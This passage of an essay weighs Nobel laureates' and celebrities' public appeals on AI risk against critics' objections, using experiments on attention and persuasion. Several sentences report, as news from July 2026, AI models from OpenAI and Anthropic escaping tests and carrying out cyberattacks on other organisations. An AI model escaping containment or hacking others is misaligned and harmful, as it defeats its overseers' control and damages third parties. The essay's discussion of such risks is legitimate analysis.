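| No automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Rome Declaration | Yes. It is mainly a judgement about responsibility |
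| Nobody should build superintelligence without strong public support | Statement on Superintelligence | Yes. It is a claim about consent |
| AI may become radically more powerful within ten years | "We Must Act Now" | No. It is a technical forecast |
| AI will cause mass job loss | Rome Declaration | No. It is an economic forecast, and the economists who study it disagree |
| AI should complement people and benefit society | "We Must Act Now" | Yes, but not the assumption that institutions built now would achieve it |
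| No fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it | Rome Declaration | Partly. Caution is a moral choice, but the danger is a technical claim |

People without technical training can avoid some of these problems by making their claims conditional. A peace laureate can say that *if* AI systems are likely to escape human control, nobody should build them without the public's consent. Ballantyne considers such claims to be within the speaker's own field. The economists came close to making a conditional claim in July. Their forecast of an unprecedented economic transformation depends on AI becoming much more powerful, which they say only "may" happen.

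The Statement on Superintelligence leaves the technical question to scientists, since it makes a broad scientific consensus on safety a condition for developing superintelligence. Prince Harry, who signed it, can reasonably ask a company to wait for that consensus without knowing how a neural network works. But he would need some technical basis for saying that the danger is close, as would any laureate who sets a deadline. Calling for governments to agree on red lines is largely a moral position, but a deadline of the end of 2026 depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

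## The case that famous names crowd out other voices

Some critics think a laureate could do harm by speaking about AI, even if right about every technical question. Journalists and legislators can attend to only so many warnings, and one from a famous person may displace one from somebody with a smaller audience.

### Misdirection

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", in which she, the linguist Emily Bender and others warned about the dangers of large language models. In March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, they responded with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media,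 but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and listed harms that the letter left out: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media was spreading everywhere, and a few people were gaining too much power.

They argued that such warnings both distract people and flatter the companies. A machine that might end the world must be very powerful, which is more or less what its makers tell investors. And if people think of the machine as an agent with its own aims, they may forget to blame the company that built it. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They complained that AI executives had met President Biden in the summer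 of 2023 and made "toothless voluntary commitments" about theoretical dangers, while the same technology was already contributing to wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination.

Others have made the objection on behalf of poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* points to the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models existed, and asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries decide that extinction is the risk that matters most.

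The critics have not softened. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna treat people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world as believers in the same hype. The political scientist Dave Karpf extended the argument to laureates in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements* (July 2026). He thinks AI companies need a steady supply of stories about how fast the future is coming, because their valuations depend on seeming to own it. In his view, sixteen laureates had just supplied one by signing the economists' statement "We Must Act Now", and its content hardly mattered.

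Karpf has some grounds for suspicion. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, as Lichtenberg reported, and Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to UVA Darden (2026). But Karpf doesn't measure whether such statements raise any company's valuation. Some appeals would also be a strange way to advertise. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want to prohibit the superintelligence that several companies are racing to build. An investor might still conclude that a product so many people fear must be powerful, but a prohibition would hurt the company far more than that impression would help it.

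Part of the critics' case also rests on their low opinion of the technology. Hanna and Bender compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and denied that the models could reason. That comparison is much less convincing now. Even Karpf, who calls the idea that AI will transform the whole economy a fairy tale, accepts that Claude Fable may be far more capable than the previous year's best models. If powerful AI is a real prospect, the critics need to show that warnings about it take attention from something else.

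#### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people:

| Date | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
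| 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

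People who read existential warnings mostly didn't worry less about immediate harms, which counts against the idea that such warnings distract people. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the 0.12-point increase could be chance. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

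In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the same measure differed by 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

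This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about deepfakes. Gilardi concluded, in a release from the University of Zurich, that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" But the critics worry mainly about institutions, and the experiments can't settle that concern. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings on AI has to divide them between the two, and a foundation has to divide its fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms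 harder to see.

The participants also read five headlines in one sitting, none of them linked to a famous person. Years of coverage of Geoffrey Hinton might have a different effect.

Talk of extinction may not work, which gives people who want much stricter control of AI a separate reason to avoid it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such talk has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

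Not all of the laureates' appeals are about extinction. Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov's 2022 plan was about platforms that profit from surveillance, a concern close to those of Gebru and her colleagues. The scholar Kate Crawford, who raised an early version of the misdirection objection with Ryan Calo in 2016, signed The Elders' call ten years later alongside Ressa and Juan Manuel Santos. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a long-standing critic of the AI companies' power, joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck in endorsing a set of demands for human control over AI, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. At least some people on each side evidently think one text can cover both kinds of harm.

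### Vagueness

The economist Noah Smith has a different complaint. A friend asked him to sign "We Must Act Now", and he refused because he could not tell which policies he would be recommending. In *Why I Didn’t Sign the “We Must Act Now” Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) expects the organisers to publish a second statement with specific proposals. He thinks few people will check who signed which statement, so anyone who signed the first will seem to support those proposals.

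Suppose 100 economists want to tax companies that replace workers with AI, and another 100 want to subsidise companies that adopt it. All 200 could sign a statement that society must steer AI towards helping people. A senator who favours the tax could then announce that 200 economists, including sixteen laureates, have called for action like hers, even though half of them think her bill would make things worse. The famous names make this more tempting, because the senator will quote the number of laureates and hardly anyone will look up what they signed.

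DeLong (2026), another economist, reposted Smith's essay and added his suspicion that people who begin by insisting that something must be done usually have a specific proposal in mind that they don't yet believe they can win support for. He wasn't sure he would have refused to sign, though, since the statement seemed to him "such a slender thing".

Smith doesn't think the text is wholly empty. He recognised its closing words, about steering AI to complement humans, as the main idea of *Power and Progress*, a book by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Acemoglu has confirmed that he helped revise the statement after the organisers approached him. "I did not feel like I could sign the initial version," he wrote, in a passage Smith quotes. So a laureate who is asked to sign a text can also change it, and other people who sign may be endorsing a compromise they had no part in.

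Smith also thinks the idea is bad, because inventors rarely know whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have predicted in 1765 what people would do with steam power, and demand for radiologists has grown despite Hinton's prediction. In Smith's view, a panel that tried to steer AI research towards creating jobs would therefore hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. Acemoglu replies that AI already has a direction. He describes the companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence as "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", in a post quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

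Andrew McAfee, who has written several books with Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the letter's organisers, also refused to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects that the last sentence commits signatories to building guardrails before anyone knows what AI will do. He rewrote it to ask for the ability to respond quickly once problems appear. The letter can seem empty to some readers and too committed to others because "steer" is loose enough for each reader to read a policy into it, and Smith and McAfee each read in one they dislike.

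Signatories also promoted policies they favour. Acemoglu wants to redirect research, and Brynjolfsson's priority is better data. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that Bengio wants "collective, democratic choices" in place of market forces. Ajay Agrawal, one of the organisers, talks about redesigning political and economic systems. A government could easily pursue one of these without the others.

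#### The organisers' reply

The organisers wanted a broad first statement, and they can point to its results. Brynjolfsson wanted economists and policymakers to take the possible disruption more seriously, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. Policymakers now know that economists who disagree about much else think the subject is urgent, and people who have done the research can follow with more specific proposals.

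The organisers also say they can't be specific yet. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, Tom Cunningham compared the present to "driving in the fog" and wanted a coordinated effort to bring clarity. The data support him. Smith points out that American employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about what they were before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson's own tracker, which covers 4.6 million workers, shows employment of people aged 22 to 25 shrinking by more than 4% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both can be true, because a fall in a few occupations may not show up in the national total. Economists also disagree about which occupations are exposed. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differ most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing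 and tax preparation.

Brynjolfsson has named at least one measure himself. In *AI, jobs, and productivity*, in Faster, Please!, he said he would be "massively boosting" the budget for economic statistics instead of cutting it. Smith would probably have had less trouble signing such a modest, concrete proposal, though it would have made a much less interesting headline.

A broad open letter on AI has been followed by a more specific one before. After the Future of Life Institute published its first open letter on AI in 2015, a group of economists and business leaders wrote their own about the economy, with lists of policy suggestions. The institute says its letter and conference inspired it. Nobody who signed the first letter automatically signed the second. The organisers of "We Must Act Now" could likewise remove much of Smith's worry by promising to ask signatories again before attaching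 their names to any proposal.

A broad coalition can still agree on specific policies. The group that Whittaker and Beck joined included a teachers' union, an actors' union and Christian leaders, and it agreed on mandatory labelling and a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. Those questions are narrower, and perhaps easier, than what to do about the labour market.

### Democratic legitimacy

In *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power* (2020), Alfred Archer, Amanda Cawston, Benjamin Matheson and Machteld Geuskens object to the epistemic power of celebrities. They define epistemic power as the ability to affect what other people think, believe and know, and to help or hinder others trying to do the same. Celebrities tend to have a great deal of this power, often without warrant, and little restrains how they use it. The philosophers see this as a threat to democratic legitimacy, because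 citizens in a democracy are supposed to have something like an equal chance to influence one another.

Their argument differs from Nathan Ballantyne's objection to experts who trespass on other fields, because a celebrity could be right and still have more power than a democracy should allow. Suppose that a woman in Nairobi who labels disturbing material for an AI company sends a newspaper an article about her working conditions, and a laureate sends the same newspaper an article about superintelligence. If the editor has room for only one and chooses the laureate's, the laureate has crowded her out without meaning to or knowing that she exists. Gebru and her colleagues had people like her in mind when they wrote in 2023 that those most affected by AI "should have a say in this conversation". They named immigrants, gig workers, artists, and workers traumatised by filtering AI systems' outputs.

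Laureates are a harder case than film stars because some of their influence is warranted, such as Ressa's on press freedom. But the public doesn't choose laureates and can't vote them out.

Defenders can reply that an appeal doesn't decide anything, since elected politicians can ignore it and often do. If laureates kept quiet, editors might well give the space to a chief executive instead of the woman in Nairobi, and AI companies already have money and lobbyists. A laureate can also use epistemic power to help others, for example by refusing an interview unless a data worker appears too. Some laureates have asked for the public to have a say, as Hinton did by signing the Statement on Superintelligence.

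These replies are reasonable, but they work only if famous people raise roughly the same concerns as the public, or at least don't crowd those concerns out.

#### Comparing 100 influential people with the public

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the fears and hopes of famous people in AI with those of the public. The famous group was Time magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. It included eleven billionaires, as well as Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who won Nobel Prizes a year later. The researchers extracted 56 distinct fears and 71 distinct hopes from Time's interviews. To represent the public, they recruited 330 Americans who matched the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. These participants produced 86 fears and 75 hopes.

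Job losses were the most common theme in both groups. To compare priorities, the researchers picked 20 fears and 20 hopes from the influential people and showed each participant ten random pairs. Participants imagined looking back from ten years in the future and chose which item in each pair they wished society had spent the money on. That comes to about 165 comparisons for each item, enough for a rough ranking. Some of the results were:

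| Public's rank out of 40 | Hope or fear |
|---|---|
| 1 | Make sure AI respects human rights |
| 3 | Don't let AI run without human oversight |
| 6 | Stop AI from destroying humanity |
| 9 | Keep AI from concentrating power in a few hands |
| 30 | Remove bias from AI used in hiring |
| 32 | Stop the exploitation of data workers in the Global South |
| 33 | Develop AI inclusively and democratically |
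| 40 | Keep strict regulation from slowing AI down |

The researchers then scored how far each group of influential people was from the public, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete disagreement. People under 38, academics and those who weren't billionaires were closest. Older people were furthest away, and billionaires and people in Silicon Valley were also far from the public. Influential women and people of colour were a rather poor match for their counterparts among the public, so choosing more diverse celebrities may not fix the problem.

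This supports the legitimacy objection against billionaires more than against laureates, many of whom are academics, though most are well over 38. It is a problem for the misdirection objection, because the public ranked preventing the destruction of humanity sixth and put hiring bias and exploited data workers, two of the critics' central concerns, in the bottom quarter. Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but people can sensibly want to spend money on protecting against an unlikely disaster, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

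A low ranking also doesn't make a harm unimportant. Few of the 330 Americans are likely to have labelled data in Kenya, and a majority can easily overlook harm to a minority. The public ranked democratic development 33rd, which makes it harder to defend by appealing to what the public wants.

The study has several weaknesses. Participants had to read the views of at least five influential people before voting, and every option came from those people, so the ranking shows which celebrity concerns the public prefers, not which concerns it would have raised on its own. Journalists chose the 100 names and the interview questions. The biography on Bender and Hanna's book website mentions that Bender was also on the list, so some of the best-known critics of famous voices are famous themselves.

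### Consultations, citizens' assemblies and the UN panel

If famous people shouldn't speak for the public, somebody has to find out what the public thinks. The simplest way is to ask for comments, but few people reply. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied government consultations on AI in three countries with a combined population of more than 400 million. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. More than half of Colombia's came from academics. Aaronson and Moreno also found little sign that officials used the submissions.

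A citizens' assembly uses a lottery instead. Organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen households and draw the members from those who accept, adjusting the odds so that the group resembles the country. Suppose half of a country's adults have no university degree, but only 100 of the 500 people who accept have none. For an assembly of 100, the organisers would draw 50 from the 100 without degrees and 50 from the 400 with them. Someone without a degree would then have a one in two chance of a seat, and someone with a degree would have a one in eight chance. The members usually get paid, hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations.

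The best-known successful citizens' assembly was in Ireland, where 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's council of ministers, it convened sixty randomly selected people and asked them how Europe should handle AI.

Assemblies would meet much of the legitimacy objection, because everyone has some chance of a seat and fame doesn't improve it. But people who accept the invitation probably care more about politics than those who decline, and adjusting for education doesn't correct for that. Whoever picks the question and the speakers has a lot of influence. Governments can ignore an assembly as easily as they ignored the comments that Aaronson and Moreno counted. An assembly of sixty Belgians also can't speak for people in Kenya. Laureates could still take part as witnesses.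 Hinton, for example, could explain to an assembly why he is frightened and take questions, but he wouldn't vote.

Critics of celebrity warnings often prefer an appointed body of experts for factual questions. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates and recommended forty for their expertise, balancing regions and sexes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. The General Assembly appointed all forty in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

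The panel summarises evidence for governments without telling them what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses. It therefore can't replace the Rome Declaration, whose signatories were mainly worried about AI in nuclear command systems. It is also more accountable to governments than to the public, since the public didn't elect its members.

Most of the members are academics and researchers, including Bengio. One is a Nobel laureate, Maria Ressa. Membership places limits on her that signing an appeal does not. She had to apply or be nominated like everyone else, her term will end, and she has 39 colleagues who can tell her when she is wrong about the technology.

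## Whether famous names win attention and change opinion

Supporters of laureates' appeals hope that a famous name will draw attention to AI, and critics fear that everyone else will get less attention as a result. Both assume that famous names attract attention, but a name that gets people to notice a warning may not get them to believe it. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found much the same about the press in 1972, in an early study of agenda-setting, as Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) recount in *Setting the AI Agenda*.

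### Search interest and coverage after the appeals

Trippenbach and colleagues tracked worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025 using Google Trends, which shows how a search phrase's popularity changes but not how many people typed it. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement that Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis signed, so the statement did make some people curious. But such searches stayed very rare throughout, and the governments' AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them.

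Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after both famous 2023 letters. They rose only in late August 2025, after news coverage of a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had used a chatbot. That coverage apparently led more people to look up regulation than the letters had, despite their hundreds of eminent signatories.

This is suggestive, but someone who read about the pause letter might have searched for "AI pause" or for Elon Musk, and the chart would not have included that search. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search data are volatile. They also work for campaign and policy groups and want campaigners to talk less about extinction. Their data end in the month that Maria Ressa announced the red lines call, which is too early to show any effect it had.

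The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, measured attention differently, by asking people to name three events that could wipe out humanity within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. The group attributes the rise mainly to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of the April participants had heard of. The letter may also have contributed, and so may a change in the sample, since the first round included Dutch people and the second only Americans.

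Any attention the 2023 letters won did not last. Noah Wilson, who has tested an article about superintelligence with a small group of readers, writes that discussion of extinction mostly dropped out of major media over the next couple of years.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, whose readers are about as receptive to such warnings as any audience, is a rough guide to how much attention the appeals of July 2026 won. *AISN #77* covered the economists' statement as one of its main subjects. *AISN #78* gave half a section to the letter from AI company employees and one sentence near the end to the Rome Declaration.

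The laureates in Rome were partly unlucky, because their declaration about what AI might do had to compete with news of an autonomous cyberattack. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected the attack on 16 July, the day the laureates signed. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped from a test and carried it out.

Signing shows stronger interest than reading, because it takes more effort. *AISN #65* reported more than 50,000 early signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence, including those of five laureates. But nobody knows how many people signed because of the laureates, how many because of Prince Harry, and how many would have signed any statement against superintelligence.

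### Opinion pages in Sweden

People other than laureates also have easy access to newspapers. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the debate and opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Three readers, with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science, sorted the articles by whether the main argument concerned a concrete risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

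Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations ten. Academics and people from industry co-wrote the other four. This mix of authors was unusual for Sweden, where voters had followed their parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. Politicians wrote nothing about existential risk, and nine of their 14 articles didn't contain any argument about risk.

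Academics also wrote eight of the eleven articles on hypothetical or existential risk, but none of those academics was a computer scientist. Computer scientists wrote almost entirely about concrete problems such as bias. The eight articles came from mathematicians, economists, philosophers and others, so editors were evidently willing to print professors writing outside their own field. One mathematician without a Nobel Prize wrote four of the eleven, more than a third of the country's published warnings.

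The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and most of the increase in articles about risk concerned concrete harms. Other research cited by Bruinsma and colleagues found that English-language coverage of generative AI jumps when there is a technical breakthrough or a dispute over policy. Newspapers seem to want articles about AI in response to events, and academic standing helps determine who gets to write them.

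The Swedish data don't show how many people read each article, and they leave out ordinary news reports, where an appeal by laureates would usually appear. A politician who writes no opinion pieces on AI may still be working on a bill.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old little known outside the AI industry, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

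The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By 13 September it had 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian all covered it. In *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), Hiscott and Hendrycks put the resignation in their headline and OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, underneath. Weeks earlier, the same newsletter had given the Rome Declaration only one sentence.

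View counts overstate the size of an audience, because one person can account for several views and each view may last only a second. There is also no public count of how many people see an appeal on the front page of a newspaper. Even so, no laureates' appeal on AI is known to have had anything like this reach.

People may have listened to Coxon because he had given something up. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A laureate gives up very little by comparison when adding a signature. But most of Coxon's audience could see only that he had quit his job, because Axios reported the lost shares when the post already had about two-thirds of the views it would have four days later.

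Other people have quit AI companies without becoming famous, and such a sacrifice usually doesn't bring an enormous audience. The comparison with Coxon implies that Leike's announcement had about six million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril", which had one million views in an early count by Red Sky Alliance. That same month, an AI investor's post called "Something Big Is Happening" passed 100 million views, according to *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026), a hostile account of such warnings. The investor had neither resigned nor won a prize, so sacrifice isn't necessary to reach an audience of that size.

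The response to Coxon's post is probably a better explanation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. The Rundown AI, a daily newsletter, credits his reply with spreading the story, since earlier resignations had drawn some notice and then faded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. A company makes news when it concedes that its critic is right, but it can leave a laureate's warning unanswered.

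Coxon also spoke at a good moment. In July, the public had learned that models from both his former employers had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Americans had held 142 protests against data centres on a single day. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had warned about automated research at the end of July, yet *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) dates the breakthrough to September. So being an insider wasn't enough either, since a thousand insiders with a carefully worded request made less news than one who quit.

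Polls suggest that many people already believed the message, though Garfinkle thinks it was an old one that they were finally scared enough to believe. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely to escape human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Coxon probably did more to increase the number of people thinking about the danger than the number who believed in it.

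That could still matter a great deal. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as an important problem. If most people already agree that AI is dangerous, a campaigner gains much more by moving AI up that list than by persuading a few more people of the danger. Pollsters could repeat the ranking question to find out whether Coxon moved AI up.

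An insider's resignation can evidently win far more attention than a list of laureates. But Coxon's case is well known because it was so extreme, so it is a poor guide to how much attention the next resignation will get.

### A laureate's name on a finance paper

The clearest evidence that a Nobel Prize changes people's judgement comes from *Nobel and Novice* (Huber and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on academic reviewers. The experiment used a real finance paper by the economists Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith shared the 2002 economics prize and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was early in his career and had 42.

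The team emailed about 3,300 researchers and asked them to review the paper for a journal. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua and some nobody. *Pandora's Box* gives the share who agreed:

- 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name
- 30.7% of those who saw no name
- 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's name

People were about a quarter more likely to take on the work when the invitation named Smith than when it was anonymous, which is an effect on attention.

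Reviewers who accept because they admire Smith may also be kinder to his paper. To measure the effect of his name on opinion, Huber and colleagues took people who had agreed to review without seeing any name and randomly gave them a copy that named Smith, Inoua or nobody. Of these reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when the paper named only Smith, 48% when it named nobody and 65% when it named only Inoua.

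Reviewers saw the same text each time. Compared with anonymity, naming Smith, the laureate, lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and naming an unknown author raised it by 17. A reviewer who can't check every step might reasonably treat Smith's record as evidence that the steps are sound, but 42 points is a very large difference for people whose task was to judge the paper itself.

We should not expect a similar swing when a laureate warns the public about AI. Economists know who Vernon Smith is, but most newspaper readers probably wouldn't recognise the names of most laureates who sign appeals. Smith was also writing about markets, the subject of his prize-winning work. The nearest equivalents are Hinton on neural networks or an economics laureate on wages, while Ressa on the control of superintelligence is much less comparable. The reviewers had no earlier opinion of the paper,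 whereas many people have firm views about AI and about whoever is warning them. The two names also differ in more than fame, since a reviewer might infer something about age or background from each.

The experiment may be a better guide to how editors and officials behave. Like the reviewers, they receive more documents than they can read and need a quick way to choose. The finding that Smith's name got more people to open the paper is probably more relevant to them than the reviewers' later opinions of it.

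Some further evidence suggests that laureates influence experts. *Effects of homophily and academic reputation* finds that candidates for the science prizes do much better when a past laureate is among their first nominators. But the nominations were not randomly assigned, and laureates may simply be good at spotting strong candidates. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, experiments on reviewers are few, often cover one journal or conference, and can contradict one another. The 42 points may therefore not hold in other settings.

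### Who delivers a warning about AI

Before its April 2023 survey, the Existential Risk Observatory ran a larger test with 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten groups of 50. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, watched a video or read an article about the danger, and then answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the Observatory's *Paper summary*. Depending on the group, 26% to 64% of participants also added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or moved it higher, and videos were more effective than articles.

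The study had no control group. Some of the rise may be politeness, because people who have just watched a film about killer AI and are then asked the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to hear.

A CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking did far better than its length or viewers' trust in CNN would have predicted. Hawking never won a Nobel Prize, but he was more famous than nearly anyone who has. His fame may not explain the result, though, because a CNBC article mostly about him got ordinary results in the same test. And after the first 80 seconds, the CNN clip is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker whom few viewers would have known. Barrat speaks well, which may be the whole explanation.

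The April 2023 round tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans:

| Item | Who warns | Moved AI up the list | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | No single famous speaker | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time | Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
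| Time | Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | A reporter questioning the White House | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

Hinton, the only Nobel laureate in the table, is near the bottom, but this doesn't show that he is unpersuasive. He had not yet won the prize, and his warning came in a Fox News article. Between 55% and 62% of participants trusted Fox News to some degree, compared with more than 80% for the other outlets. The Observatory concludes that trusted outlets work better, but the speaker, outlet, format and argument all changed between rows, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

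The groups were also small, with 50 people in each. The gap between 48% and 30% is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so there may be no true gap.

Only a few researchers have held the message fixed and changed the speaker. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did so with 2,142 American adults in an experiment published by an economics institute in Bonn. Participants read a short text about AI's effect on the environment. It was either positive, about saving energy in buildings, or negative, about electricity use that rivals whole countries'. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. These are the changes relative to the control group:

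| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a text moved people's responses by 20 to 30 points, while the identity of the speaker moved them by two at most. The speaker made a detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it, and with so many outcomes that result could easily be chance. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which researchers varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was, and again only the message mattered.

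This is the best evidence that the messenger matters less than campaigners think, but it is only moderately relevant to laureates. Neither speaker was famous, and both relied on the same authority, since the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. People may also care more about who is speaking when the claim is about something as hard to check as human extinction.

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes, then answered objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity, assuming that AI companies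 carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer.

The speaker was one of the researchers, there was no control group, and 93% of the audience already thought the risk should be a global priority. Nobody can tell from this how a laureate would have done in his place. The more useful result is about who changed their minds:

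| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

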